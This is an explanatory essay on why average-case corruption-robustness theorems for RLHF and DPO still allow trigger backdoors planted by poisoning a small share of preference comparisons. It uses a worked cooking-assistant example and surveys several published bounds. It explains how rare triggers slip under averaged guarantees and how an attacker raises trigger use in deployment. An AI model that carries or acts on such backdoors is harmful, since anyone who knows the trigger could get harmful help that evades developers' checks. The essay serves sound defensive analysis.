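# Why average-case corruption-robustness guarantees still permit trigger backdoors

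## Preference learning, poisoned data and trigger backdoors

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it to make language models more helpful and to teach them to refuse harmful requests. The judgements come from many people, some of whom may be careless or malicious, so researchers have designed training methods with a corruption-robustness guarantee. This is a proof that the trained model performs nearly as well as the best one available, even if an adversary has tampered with a given share of the training data.

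An adversary might use such tampering to plant a trigger backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, such as an unusual word, in which case it does what the attacker chose. A proof of robustness to 1% corruption usually doesn't rule this out, even if the attacker controls no more than 1% of the data, because such proofs usually bound performance averaged over inputs, and a rare trigger barely changes the average.

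### From comparisons to a policy

Preference learning uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label recording which answer somebody preferred. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the label only means that one answer was preferred to the other, and both may be wrong.

Learning from such labels takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for contests between pairs of items. It gives each answer a hidden score, its reward r, and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

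P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Honest labellers also often disagree under this model. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 1, so an honest labeller picks the worse answer at least 27% of the time. An adversary's false labels therefore look just like many of the honest ones.

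A reward model is a neural network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually make one by giving a language model a new output layer that produces a single number, then adjusting the network until its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible. They then train the policy, the language model that answers people. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the answer. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers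 now run it alongside other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy π takes the reference policy π₀, multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

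r(A) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. This leaves a formula for the preference probability in terms of the two policies, with no separate reward, and DPO uses it to fit π to the comparisons. An attacker's false labels therefore act on the policy directly rather than through a reward model.

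### Poisoned comparisons

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an attack on a model during training. Preference learning is obviously exposed to poisoning because anyone who supplies preference comparisons can submit a false one. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the comparisons behind the most popular language models, and some products also collect them from ordinary users.

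A robustness theorem needs a limit on the adversary, since nothing can be learned from data that is false throughout. The corruption fraction, written ε, is the largest share of training examples that the theorem allows the adversary to have changed. The poisoning budget, k, is the same limit as a count. Take a cooking assistant whose developer trains it on 100,000 comparisons. At ε = 1% the budget is 1,000 comparisons, and the developer does not know which 1,000. (The cooking assistant is the running example from here on.)

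What the adversary may do to each example matters as much as the number of examples. A label flip swaps the winner and the loser but leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) stresses that this constrains the attacker, who has to work with existing comparisons. A stronger adversary replaces the whole example with a new prompt, answers and label. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) allows for both kinds of change, whereas *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves its bounds only for flips. A proof for flips does not automatically apply to an adversary who can write new examples, even at the same ε.

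### Trigger backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that developers can usually detect it because standard performance metrics fall sharply. A backdoor causes harmful behavior on a small set of inputs and leaves those metrics roughly unchanged.

The trigger can be any feature of the input that switches on the attacker's chosen behaviour. *GREAT* (2025) describes attacks on language models that used rare tokens, natural phrases, sentence structure and writing style as triggers. Suppose an attacker wants the cooking assistant to recommend pancakes whenever a prompt mentions quinces. If the attack works, the assistant still suggests potatoes to a user who asks what to serve with roast chicken, but it recommends pancakes if the user asks about roast chicken and quinces. This example is harmless, but serious attacks have the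 same structure. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) got reward models to favour harmful answers after a secret word.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) defines a backdoor by a yes-or-no test for a trigger in the input. The model is benign on inputs without the trigger (clean inputs) and gives an output the attacker specified on inputs with it (triggered inputs). *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that bears more directly on robustness proofs. The backdoored function must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on at most a small share of ordinary inputs. Because this definition already requires near-agreement on average, proving that a model nearly agrees with a benign one on average excludes a backdoor only if the proven limit on disagreement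 is smaller than the trigger's probability among ordinary inputs.

The trigger probability, p, is how often the trigger occurs in the distribution that the guarantee averages over. In the running example, one prompt in 10,000 mentions quinces, so p = 0.0001.

That figure shows how flipping labels differs from replacing examples. If the training prompts follow the same distribution, an honest set of 100,000 comparisons contains about ten that mention quinces. An attacker who can only flip labels, even with a budget of 1,000 flips, has only about ten labels to flip that bear directly on quince prompts. An attacker who can replace 1,000 examples can fill them all with quince comparisons in which pancakes win. Corrupted examples then make up 1% of the whole dataset but about 99% of the quince comparisons.

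### Average-case, conditional and per-input guarantees

The table gives invented figures for the cooking assistant after a successful attack. Each exchange consists of one prompt and one answer, with a reward between 0 and 1. Lost reward is the best policy's reward minus the assistant's, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The first three rows exclude prompts that mention quinces.

| Prompt type | Share of prompts | Average lost reward | Contribution to the overall average |
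|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner recipes | 70% | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| Baking | 25% | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Storing food | 4.99% | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| Anything that mentions quinces | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| All prompts | 100% | 0.0106 | 0.0106 |

An average-case guarantee bounds the error or lost reward averaged over an input distribution. If the limit is 0.05, the assistant passes easily. If it treated quince prompts as well as baking prompts, its average would be 0.0105, so the backdoor adds only about 0.0001. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves the same effect for molecule classifiers. Adding a trigger rule to a clean classifier raises its error rate on ordinary data by at most the probability that the trigger appears in that data. The average also depends on the mix of prompts staying the same. Anyone who knows the trigger can put "quince" in every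 prompt they send, so the deployment trigger share, q, which is how often the trigger occurs in actual use, can be far higher than p.

A conditional guarantee bounds the average within a named group of inputs. If average lost reward is limited to 0.05 for each row of the table, the assistant fails on quinces. But the result depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts only by topic, and all the quince questions are about storing food. The storage group then makes up 5% of prompts, its average lost reward is 0.022, and the assistant passes for every topic.

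A per-input guarantee bounds the loss at a given input, however rare that input is. The loss on the prompt "How long does quince jelly keep?" is 1, the maximum, so the assistant fails there however prompts are grouped. A per-input guarantee also covers individual failures that a group average can hide. An average loss of 0.01 on baking prompts could mean that every answer is slightly flawed, or that one in a hundred is worthless.

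Statisticians face the same problem when predicting outcomes for individual patients. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells each patient a range for the likely effect of a drug. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Barber and colleagues also consider a guarantee that covers every group above a minimum size, say 10% of patients. It would protect patients under 25 only if their group were that large. A similar guarantee about prompts would not cover the quince prompts, which make up only 0.01% of the total. People would want a guarantee for each individual patient, but without assumptions about the data, no method can provide one unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average, apart from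 special cases in which exactly the same patient profile keeps recurring.

Average-case claims are also easy to check. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) notes that a few random samples are enough to verify average accuracy. A guarantee of accuracy on every input would rule out backdoored inputs, but no efficient test can confirm it.

Suppose that the cooking assistant's developer used a training method proven to keep the suboptimality gap at or below 0.05 when ε = 1%. This gap, which Mandal and colleagues bound, is the expected reward of the best policy (or of some chosen target policy) minus that of the learned policy. The attacker replaced 1,000 comparisons, which is within the budget, and every assumption of the theorem holds. On these figures, the proof does not exclude the quince backdoor, because the assistant that recommends pancakes has a gap of 0.0106 (the bottom line of the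 table), well below the bound. The bound does not establish whether 1,000 comparisons would be enough to plant the backdoor in a real model.

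## Reading what a corruption-robustness theorem bounds

"Robust to 1% corruption" is too short a description to show whether a training method excludes a backdoor. The theorem behind the description settles four further points:

- what the adversary may change (labels only, or prompts and answers too) and whether they see the data first
- what quantity the theorem bounds, such as lost reward, error in the model's parameters or distance from another model
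- which distribution the bound averages over
- what coverage the theorem assumes, meaning how well the honest data represent the situations that matter for the learned policy

The theorems of Mandal and colleagues make a good first case because they cover RLHF from the preference comparisons to the final policy and assume an adversary who can forge whole examples.

### The adversary and the average

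Mandal and colleagues work with comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of H situations and actions, where H is the horizon. For an assistant that answers a single prompt, H is 1, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. The setting is a linear Markov decision process, in which d numerical features φ describe each situation-action pair. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ, and the probabilities of the next situation are also linear in them. Learning the reward means estimating the weights θ.

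The adversary inspects the whole dataset and alters up to εN of its N examples in any way. Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, but statisticians usually use that name for a weaker model. In Huber's model, each example has a probability ε of coming from a distribution that the adversary picked, so the adversary can't choose which honest examples to overwrite. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses the stronger definition and calls it strong contamination. In the cooking assistant's case, an adversary who can choose could overwrite all ten or so honest quince comparisons, removing all honest evidence about quinces, and still have about 990 forgeries left. Under Huber's model, nearly all ten would remain.

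The theorems bound the expected suboptimality gap in total reward over all H steps. The expectation is taken over starting situations, the environment's random responses and the policy's own choices, so for the cooking assistant it is an average over prompts. The bound holds even for the worst-case adversary, but it still limits only the average gap across prompts.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

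Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the weights θ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and it counts every comparison. Trimmed maximum likelihood leaves out the fraction ε that fits worst. It chooses θ and a subset S of (1 − ε)N comparisons together, so as to maximise

Σ log P(label | θ), summed over the comparisons in S.

With 100,000 comparisons and ε = 1%, it would fit 99,000 and ignore 1,000. Finding the best subset is hard in general, so Mandal and colleagues use an approximation. Their full algorithm for well-covered data has five steps:

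1. Split the data at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate how much the features of paired answers differ in each direction, with a method that tolerates outliers.
3. Rescale the second part so that these differences have the same spread in every direction, then filter out the outliers. This step deals with forged answers, because the trimming procedure alone works only against false labels.
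4. Start from θ = 0. Keep the 99% of comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current θ, refit θ to them, and repeat until the fit improves by less than ε².
5. Give the estimated reward and the third part to an existing algorithm for robust offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset without trying out any actions.

Trimming does not reliably remove the corrupted comparisons. Honest labellers pick the worse answer so often that far more than 1,000 honest labels fit badly, so trimming could discard only honest comparisons and leave all the corrupted ones in. The proof allows for this because it relies only on at least (1 − 2ε)N honest comparisons remaining, which would be 98,000 here if the data were not split. Each remaining corrupted comparison can shift θ only by a limited amount, and the honest comparisons counteract the shift in every direction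 they cover well.

### The confidence set and the pessimistic policy

If the data cover some directions poorly, the estimate can fit the labels well and still be far from the true weights. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a confidence set, which contains every θ whose average log-probability for the labels is within ζ of the estimate's:

ζ = 6εH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ).

The guarantee may fail with probability δ. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which accounts for corruption.

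They then choose the policy with the highest pessimistic score. This score is the policy's expected reward minus that of a reference policy, calculated with the θ in the set that makes the difference smallest. The subtraction is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Using the smallest difference penalizes policies that rely on answers that look good only because there is little data about them. The score is still an average over prompts, though, so the pessimism applies to the reward function and not to which prompt arrives.

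The allowance for corruption grows quickly with the number of features, d. For H = 1 and ε = 1%, it is 0.06√d. Setting θ = 0 rates all answers equally and gives every label a probability of 50%, so its average log-probability is −0.69. No estimate can average above 0, so θ = 0 is at most 0.69 below the best estimate. Once d reaches 134, ζ exceeds 0.69 and the set always contains θ = 0. Every policy then scores at most zero under the pessimistic rule. The reference policy scores exactly zero, so the rule gives no reason to depart from it.

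### Three coverage assumptions

Coverage is a property of the honest data. Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in a comparison. For a unit vector w in feature space, the average of (w·x)² over the honest comparisons measures how much can be learned from them about the reward in that direction.

Uniform coverage requires this average to be at least some ξ > 0 in every direction, for H = 1. Mandal and colleagues also require a similar condition on the sums of paired feature vectors. Their theorem needs ξ ≥ 5ε, which is 0.05 at 1% corruption. This is demanding. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the squared length of x is at most 4. The d directions share that total, so ξ can't exceed 4/d, and the theorem can't apply to more than 80 features. A feature that is non-zero only on quince prompts would also break the assumption, because its average could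 be at most 0.0004. When the assumption does hold, the gap is at most a constant times

((H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ) · ε · e^√(ln(1/(2δε))).

The last factor grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so Mandal and colleagues describe the bound as nearly proportional to ε.

A low relative condition number is a weaker requirement because it compares the data with the target policy instead of requiring information about every direction. Take the average of (w·x)² when one of the two answers comes from the target policy, and divide it by the same average in the data. The largest ratio over all directions is the relative condition number, α, and it must be finite. Directions that the target policy never uses don't matter. The resulting bound is proportional to ε^(1/4) when ε is small. The exponent is weak because the algorithm can query the robust learner only for how good a policy is under a given θ, and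 has to estimate the slope from many such queries. The theorem also needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε³. At ε = 1% that is a million, before multiplying by a power of d, so the cooking assistant's 100,000 would probably be too few.

The third assumption, a bounded generalized coverage ratio, concerns the target policy's average feature vector, m. Let Σ be the matrix of average squares and products of the summed feature vectors in the data. The assumption is that

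mᵀ Σ⁻² m < ν

for some finite ν. If m has length 1 and points in a direction where Σ has the value 0.1, the left side is 100. Mandal and colleagues design a learner for this case that returns the slope as well as the policy, and the bound improves to √ε. Their final result assumes a finite relative condition number as well.

The table shows the part of each bound that depends on ε, with δ = 5%. The factor κ measures how sharply the reward difference changes with the preference probability, and is about 5 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

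| Coverage assumption | Dependence on ε | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% | Main other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ε alone | 0.01 | 0.0001 | (H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ |
| Uniform | ε with its slowly growing factor | 0.14 | 0.003 | (H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 | H^(5/4) d^(3/4) α^(1/4) |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 | νκH²d^(3/2) |

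At 1% corruption, then, the "nearly linear" bound is no better than the square root. The other factors make all three much larger. Suppose H = 1, there are only ten features, and the unstated constants equal 1. Even with the largest conceivable ξ, 0.4, the uniform-coverage bound is about 1.4. The √ε bound is about 3 before multiplying by ν and κ. A policy can lose at most 1 on a one-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, so these bounds rule out no possible loss. The bounds are even worse for longer tasks. At H = 10, H³ is 1,000, although the largest possible loss is only 10. The real loss may be far below the bound, but these theorems provide a much weaker guarantee than the 0.05 supposed for the cooking assistant.

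The uniform-coverage result also has an error in its constants. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, found a reversed inequality in an earlier version of the proof. Correcting it multiplies the bound by roughly 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest possible difference in reward. This factor is about 5 for B = 1 and 150 for B = 5. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper includes an exponential factor in the appendix, but the theorem in the main text still omits it.

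### Four related theorems

Mandal and colleagues build on *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which studies data that record rewards directly. In both papers, the adversary sees the data and replaces up to εN examples, and the bounds concern expected total reward, averaged over starting situations. The 2021 paper's bound is proportional to ε with uniform coverage and to √ε with a low relative condition number.

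Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap much smaller than dHε. As in the quince attack, the adversary concentrates on a rare case. If the data cover d combinations of situation and action, the rarest makes up at most 1/d of the data, so an adversary who uses the whole corruption budget there can corrupt a share dε of its examples. With 20 combinations and ε = 1%, that share is 20%. The learner can't tell whether the rewards it sees there are uncorrupted, and either assumption is wrong in one of two possible worlds. When d reaches 1/ε, robustness becomes impossible in the worst case. The loss in this proof affects the average because the learner can meet the poisoned choice at every step, whereas the cooking assistant meets quinces once in 10,000 prompts.

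A second negative result is that, without full coverage, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown corruption fraction ε. Someone has to supply a value for ε, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that value is.

Zhou and colleagues consider a weaker adversary, who inspects the data but changes only labels. They study one-step tasks with linear rewards for RLHF, and a comparable class of policies for DPO. They first bound the error in the parameters, then convert it into a bound on expected reward. With uniform coverage, the RLHF argument takes four steps:

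1. If every x has length at most 1, changing one label shifts that comparison's contribution to the gradient by at most 1.
2. Changing a fraction ε of the labels therefore shifts the average gradient by at most ε.
3. Uniform coverage makes the loss function curve upwards in every direction, by at least γξ/2, where 1/γ is the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B). The shifted gradient can then move the estimate by at most 2ε/(γξ).
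4. The lost reward is at most twice the error in the parameters, or 4ε/(γξ).

Sampling error adds a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. At ε = 1% and B = 1, the corruption term is 0.2/ξ. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the bound reaches 1 with only five features. The argument involves no trimming, and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood apart from an adjustment for privacy. A corruption-robustness theorem of this kind therefore doesn't imply that the developer added any defence.

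Without uniform coverage, the bounds for both RLHF and DPO are proportional to √ε. The RLHF version uses pessimism and needs good coverage only for the policy it is compared against, while the DPO version needs it for every policy in the class. Zhou and colleagues also show that when a system randomly flips some labels to protect labellers' privacy, the corruption term is larger if the adversary acts after the flips than if it acts before them, by a factor of about 2.2 at a privacy parameter of 1.

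Nika and colleagues extend the strong-contamination setting to several agents, each with its own preferences. They bound the Nash gap, which is the sum over agents of the expected reward each could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A small gap means that no agent can gain much by deviating alone, but the outcome may still be poor. The bound is nearly proportional to ε with uniform coverage, and proportional to √ε if the data cover one equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. The algorithms for both bounds take an impractical amount of computation, so they also give a faster one for a looser kind of equilibrium.

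Yang and colleagues instead bound how far the attacked model can end up from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean data. Their method, Trim-K Robust-DPO, assumes that the adversary flips at most K labels. Before training, it removes the K comparisons whose two answers differ most in their features, since flipping those would do the most damage. It ignores the labels when choosing what to remove, unlike trimmed maximum likelihood, which discards comparisons whose labels fit badly. The theorems bound the error in the gradient, then the distance between the two models' parameters, and finally the KL divergence between their policies, which measures how differently they distribute probability over answers. The KL bound holds for each prompt as well as on average, because in this class of models the parameters control every answer.

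None of these quantities measures lost reward. If DPO on clean data would have produced a poor policy, a policy close to it may also be poor. Trimming can also add error by discarding honest data. Suppose that all 100,000 comparisons have feature differences of length 1, that β = 1 and that K = 1,000. The general formula limits the gradient error to about 0.03, of which 0.02 is an allowance for discarding honest data, whereas flipping 1,000 labels in undefended DPO would shift the gradient by at most 0.01. Trimming is more useful when a few comparisons have much larger differences than the rest. The developer must also choose a K high enough for the guarantee to hold, but setting it too high discards more honest data.

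| Work | What the adversary may change | Quantity bounded | Averaged over | Coverage assumed | Dependence on corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Any part of εN examples | Lost expected reward | Starting situations and what follows | Uniform; or low relative condition number | ε; or √ε |
| Mandal and colleagues | Any part of εN comparisons | Lost expected reward | Starting situations and what follows | Uniform; low relative condition number; or that plus bounded generalized coverage ratio | Nearly ε; ε^(1/4); or √ε |
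| Zhou and colleagues | Labels of εN comparisons | Parameter error, then lost expected reward | Prompts, for the reward bound | Uniform (RLHF); or relative to one policy (RLHF) or all policies (DPO) | ε; or √ε |
| Nika and colleagues | Any part of εN comparisons | Expected gain from deviating alone | What follows from a fixed starting situation | Uniform; or one equilibrium and all single-agent deviations | Nearly ε; or √ε |
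| Yang and colleagues | K label flips | Gradient error, parameter distance and KL divergence from clean-data DPO | Prompts, though the KL bound also holds for each one | Some information in every direction that training uses, after trimming | About K/N for parameters and (K/N)² for KL, if K is small |

### What the experiments cover

Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations with a linear model in a large grid world. They leave the effect of corruption on fine-tuning large language models to future work.

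Zhou and colleagues trained a language model, GPT2-large, which is tiny by current standards. They used 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions and flipped labels at random, so the experiment doesn't show what a deliberate attacker could achieve. They wanted to test whether the order of privacy protection and corruption matters outside linear models, and in this experiment the order did matter.

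Yang and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, but their main experiments don't fine-tune a language model. The policy chooses among existing answers using 384 features from a fixed text-embedding model. They flipped 30% of 160,000 training comparisons and measured the average KL divergence from the clean-data policy on held-out prompts. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest feature differences, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The gain was much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, where adding trimming to a version of DPO that penalises large parameter changes reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. They also ran preliminary tests on small nonlinear policies, which their guarantees don't cover.

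The restriction to linear models is partly due to a gap in the underlying statistics. Nika and colleagues explain that removing it would require a corruption-robust maximum likelihood method for a wider class than generalized linear models, and they know of none.

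## Calculating how much triggered harm fits inside the bound

Suppose a much tighter theorem than any of these bounded the cooking assistant's suboptimality gap at 0.01 under 1% corruption. A policy that fails on every quince prompt could still have a gap well below that bound.

### Splitting the average

Sort the prompts into those that contain the trigger, which make up a share p, and those that don't. Write G_trig for the average lost reward on triggered prompts and G_clean for the average on clean ones. The suboptimality gap G is then

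G = p · G_trig + (1 − p) · G_clean.

A theorem guarantees that G is at most some bound B. If it compares the learned policy with the best possible one, lost reward can't be negative on any prompt, so G_clean is at least 0. Dropping that term and dividing by p gives

G_trig ≤ B / p.

Let R be the largest possible loss on one prompt. No average loss can exceed R, so the inequality adds information only if B/p is less than R. If p ≤ B/R, a policy could incur the maximum loss on every triggered prompt and still satisfy the theorem's bound, provided it did well enough on clean prompts.

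For the cooking assistant, R = 1 and p = 0.0001. Total failure on quinces lowers expected reward by 0.0001, a hundredth of the 0.01 bound. The assistant could therefore fail completely on a hundred separate triggers, each as rare as quinces, without exceeding the bound. The table repeats the calculation for four bounds at ε = 1%, with all constants and other factors set to 1.

| Bound B | Origin | Triggers it doesn't limit | B/p for quinces (the largest possible loss is 1) |
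|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ε | One prompt in 100, or rarer | 100 |
| 0.05 | The guarantee supposed earlier | One prompt in 20, or rarer | 500 |
| 0.10 | √ε | One prompt in 10, or rarer | 1,000 |
| 0.32 | ε^(1/4) | About one prompt in 3, or rarer | 3,200 |

Ordinary mistakes use up some of the allowance, but this hardly helps to exclude backdoors. The backdoored assistant described earlier has a gap of 0.0106, of which clean prompts contribute 0.0105. A bound of 0.0104 would exclude it, but would also exclude the same assistant without the backdoor. Only a bound between 0.0105 and 0.0106 would exclude just the backdoored version.

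The allowance is even larger if the theorem compares the learned policy with a chosen target policy instead of the best one, as some results of Mandal and colleagues do. The learned policy may beat the target on clean prompts, which makes G_clean negative and offsets losses on triggered prompts. If it beats the target by an average of 0.02 on clean prompts, the triggered prompts can contribute about B + 0.02 to the gap.

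The same division works for other averages. Christiano and colleagues extend their definition of a backdoor to functions with numerical outputs. They require the average squared difference from the original function to be small, but the difference on the trigger to be at least 1. If a theorem limits the average squared error of such a function, for example a reward model, to V, the error on triggered inputs can still be as large as √(V/p). With V = 0.0001, the typical error is 0.01, but the scores for quince answers could all be wrong by 1.

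### How little corruption would be enough

A theorem excludes total failure on quinces only when B is below pR, which is 0.0001. If B = ε, the corruption fraction must be under 0.01%, or fewer than ten of the 100,000 comparisons. If B = √ε, the fraction must be under one in 100 million, so even one corrupted comparison is too many.

Mandal and colleagues note that most of their bounds also contain a sampling-error term of the form c/√N, which they leave out by assuming that the number of comparisons, N, is large. With c = 1 and N = 100,000, that term is about 0.003, or thirty times the average harm from the quince backdoor, so a bound of this form couldn't exclude total failure on quinces even if no comparisons were corrupted. Getting the term below 0.0001 would take more than 100 million comparisons.

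An evaluator using B/p also has to estimate p from data that the attacker hasn't touched. After the attack, about 1% of the training comparisons mention quinces, a hundred times the natural rate. Estimating p from the poisoned data would give a limit on the triggered loss that is a hundred times too low.

### Triggers that never occur naturally

A backdoored policy could satisfy every corruption-robustness guarantee, however small its ε, if p = 0. Suppose a policy meets all the guarantees, and a second policy gives different answers only on inputs that have probability zero under the averaging distribution. The two policies have the same expected reward, so they satisfy the same bounds on that average.

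If p is positive, whether a backdoor fits inside the bound depends on ε. A policy that is perfect on clean prompts and loses R on triggered ones has a gap of pR, so it satisfies the guarantee only while pR ≤ B(ε). With clean mistakes included, the condition becomes pR + (1 − p)G_clean ≤ B(ε). As ε shrinks, B(ε) eventually falls below pR if there is enough data to make sampling error negligible. The guarantee therefore rules out the backdoor when ε is small enough, but permits it at any corruption level a developer is likely to assume.

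*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) builds its theory around the case p = 0. The attacker modifies a classifier's inputs with a patch that leaves their correct labels unchanged. In one example, the attacker adds an invisible pixel or a special character to spam messages, labels them "not spam" and puts them in a spam filter's training data. The attack succeeds if the filter learns to let marked spam through and still classifies ordinary email correctly. Formally, the backdoored classifier can agree with the true labels with probability 1 on natural data, so its average error there is zero.

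Real text comes close to this. If every letter were equally likely, the chance of typing a particular 20-letter string would be about 5 in 10^29. An attacker who can choose the trigger has little reason to use a word like "quince", which is much more likely to appear by chance.

### A published bound for rare triggers

The inequality for molecule classifiers in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* is an instance of the same arithmetic, and its exact form is slightly tighter than p. The trigger rule gives the attacker's target label to every triggered molecule, which is correct for those that really have that label. New errors can come only from the other triggered molecules, so the error rate rises by at most

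Pr(the trigger is present and the true label differs from the target label).

If a chemical motif occurs in one molecule in 10,000, and 70% of the molecules containing it already have the target label, the backdoor raises the average error by at most 0.00003. Similarly, a backdoor that suggests pancakes when a user mentions quince jam may do no harm, because pancakes can be a good suggestion for someone with a jar of it.

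The bound applies to an idealised classifier whose clean behaviour doesn't change, but training on poisoned data might also alter predictions for molecules without the trigger. The paper adds that a rare motif isn't necessarily stealthy, because it can make the poisoned molecules look unusual. Its attack therefore favours motifs that keep the poisoned molecules similar to clean molecules with the target label.

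### Whether training would produce the backdoor

The argument so far shows only that the theorem doesn't exclude a backdoored policy, not that the algorithm would output one. A bound of 0.05 means that the learned policy has a gap of 0.05 or less. Some policies within that bound recommend pancakes with quinces and others don't. Which kind the algorithm outputs depends on its design, the model class and the attack.

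Manoj and Blum prove that training produces the backdoor under certain conditions. The classifier must have features that are always zero in clean data, and the patch must make at least one of them nonzero. The learner picks any classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data. With enough clean and patched examples, this classifier is very likely to be accurate on clean inputs and wrong on most patched ones.

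The number of patched examples required doesn't depend on the number of clean ones. It is proportional to

(V + log(1/δ)) / a,

where V is the VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is), δ is the probability that the attack fails to work as planned, and a is the share of patched inputs that the attacker is willing to see classified correctly. With V = 50, δ = 5%, a = 10% and a constant of 1, the attacker needs about 530 examples. That is 0.5% of a dataset of 100,000 but only 0.005% of one of 10 million. An attack of fixed size therefore fits within an ever smaller ε as the dataset grows.

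This result doesn't carry over directly to preference learning, because it assumes that some classifier in the class fits every training label, clean and poisoned, whereas honest preference labels contradict one another. Manoj and Blum also show that attacks of this type can't succeed against some model classes.

The trimming step in Mandal and colleagues' method could miss the forged quince comparisons, especially since they are all consistent with one another. The filter for outlying features might remove them first, because few uncorrupted comparisons vary in the quince direction. Either outcome is compatible with a bound on the average.

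Rarity may even make a backdoor easier to learn. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) bounds a poisoned model's error separately on clean and triggered inputs, for triggers that shift an input by a fixed amount. Larger shifts make the attack more successful, and a shift of a given size works best when it moves inputs in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. Poisoned examples far from the clean data interfere less with what the model learns about clean inputs. An unusual trigger also has a small p, so the attacker has two reasons to choose one.

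Experiments confirm that training can produce both behaviours at once. In the molecular study, an attacker tried to poison 10% of the training records for GROVER, a pretrained model of molecules. On one benchmark, the resulting classifier correctly classified 86% of unmodified molecules and gave the attacker's label to 99% of triggered molecules whose correct label was different. The cooking assistant example assumes only 1% corruption, and this result doesn't show whether that would be enough.

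Conversely, a proof that a model fails on some input doesn't show how often it fails or how hard the failures are to trigger, so those still have to be measured. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which studies whether safeguards can enforce rules on language models' outputs, includes a theorem about unavoidable errors. The paper notes that the theorem doesn't set a minimum for the average error, or determine how likely a successful attack would be or how much effort it would take.

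### Why a small expected loss can be a large harm

If quince prompts only occur naturally, a loss of 0.0001 is small enough that it is reasonable for the theorem to permit it. Suppose the assistant answers a million prompts a day. About 100 mention quinces, and the backdoor reduces total reward by 100 units. Ordinary mistakes on the other prompts reduce it by about 10,500, so a developer who wants people to eat well should fix those first.

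But the calculation assumes that triggers keep arriving at their natural rate, and an attacker who knows the trigger decides when to use it. In deployment, the average loss is

q · G_trig + (1 − q) · G_clean,

where q is the deployment trigger share. At q = 1%, the cooking assistant's average loss is 0.02, about twice its original value. It passes the guaranteed 0.05 when q reaches 4%. On the attacker's own prompts, where q can be 100%, the loss is 1. The theorem remains true throughout, because it concerns an average over a different distribution. Converting its bound to the new distribution means multiplying it by as much as q/p. For q = 1% that factor is 100, which turns 0.05 into 5, although the largest possible loss is 1.

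Who the shift harms depends on the backdoor. Someone who puts "quince" in all their own prompts harms only themselves. A spammer who marks every message gets spam into other people's inboxes, even though no natural email contains the mark. The secret word that Rando and Tramèr trained reward models to respond to is similarly dangerous. A policy trained on those rewards could give harmful help to anyone who knows the word, and that person could use the help against others.

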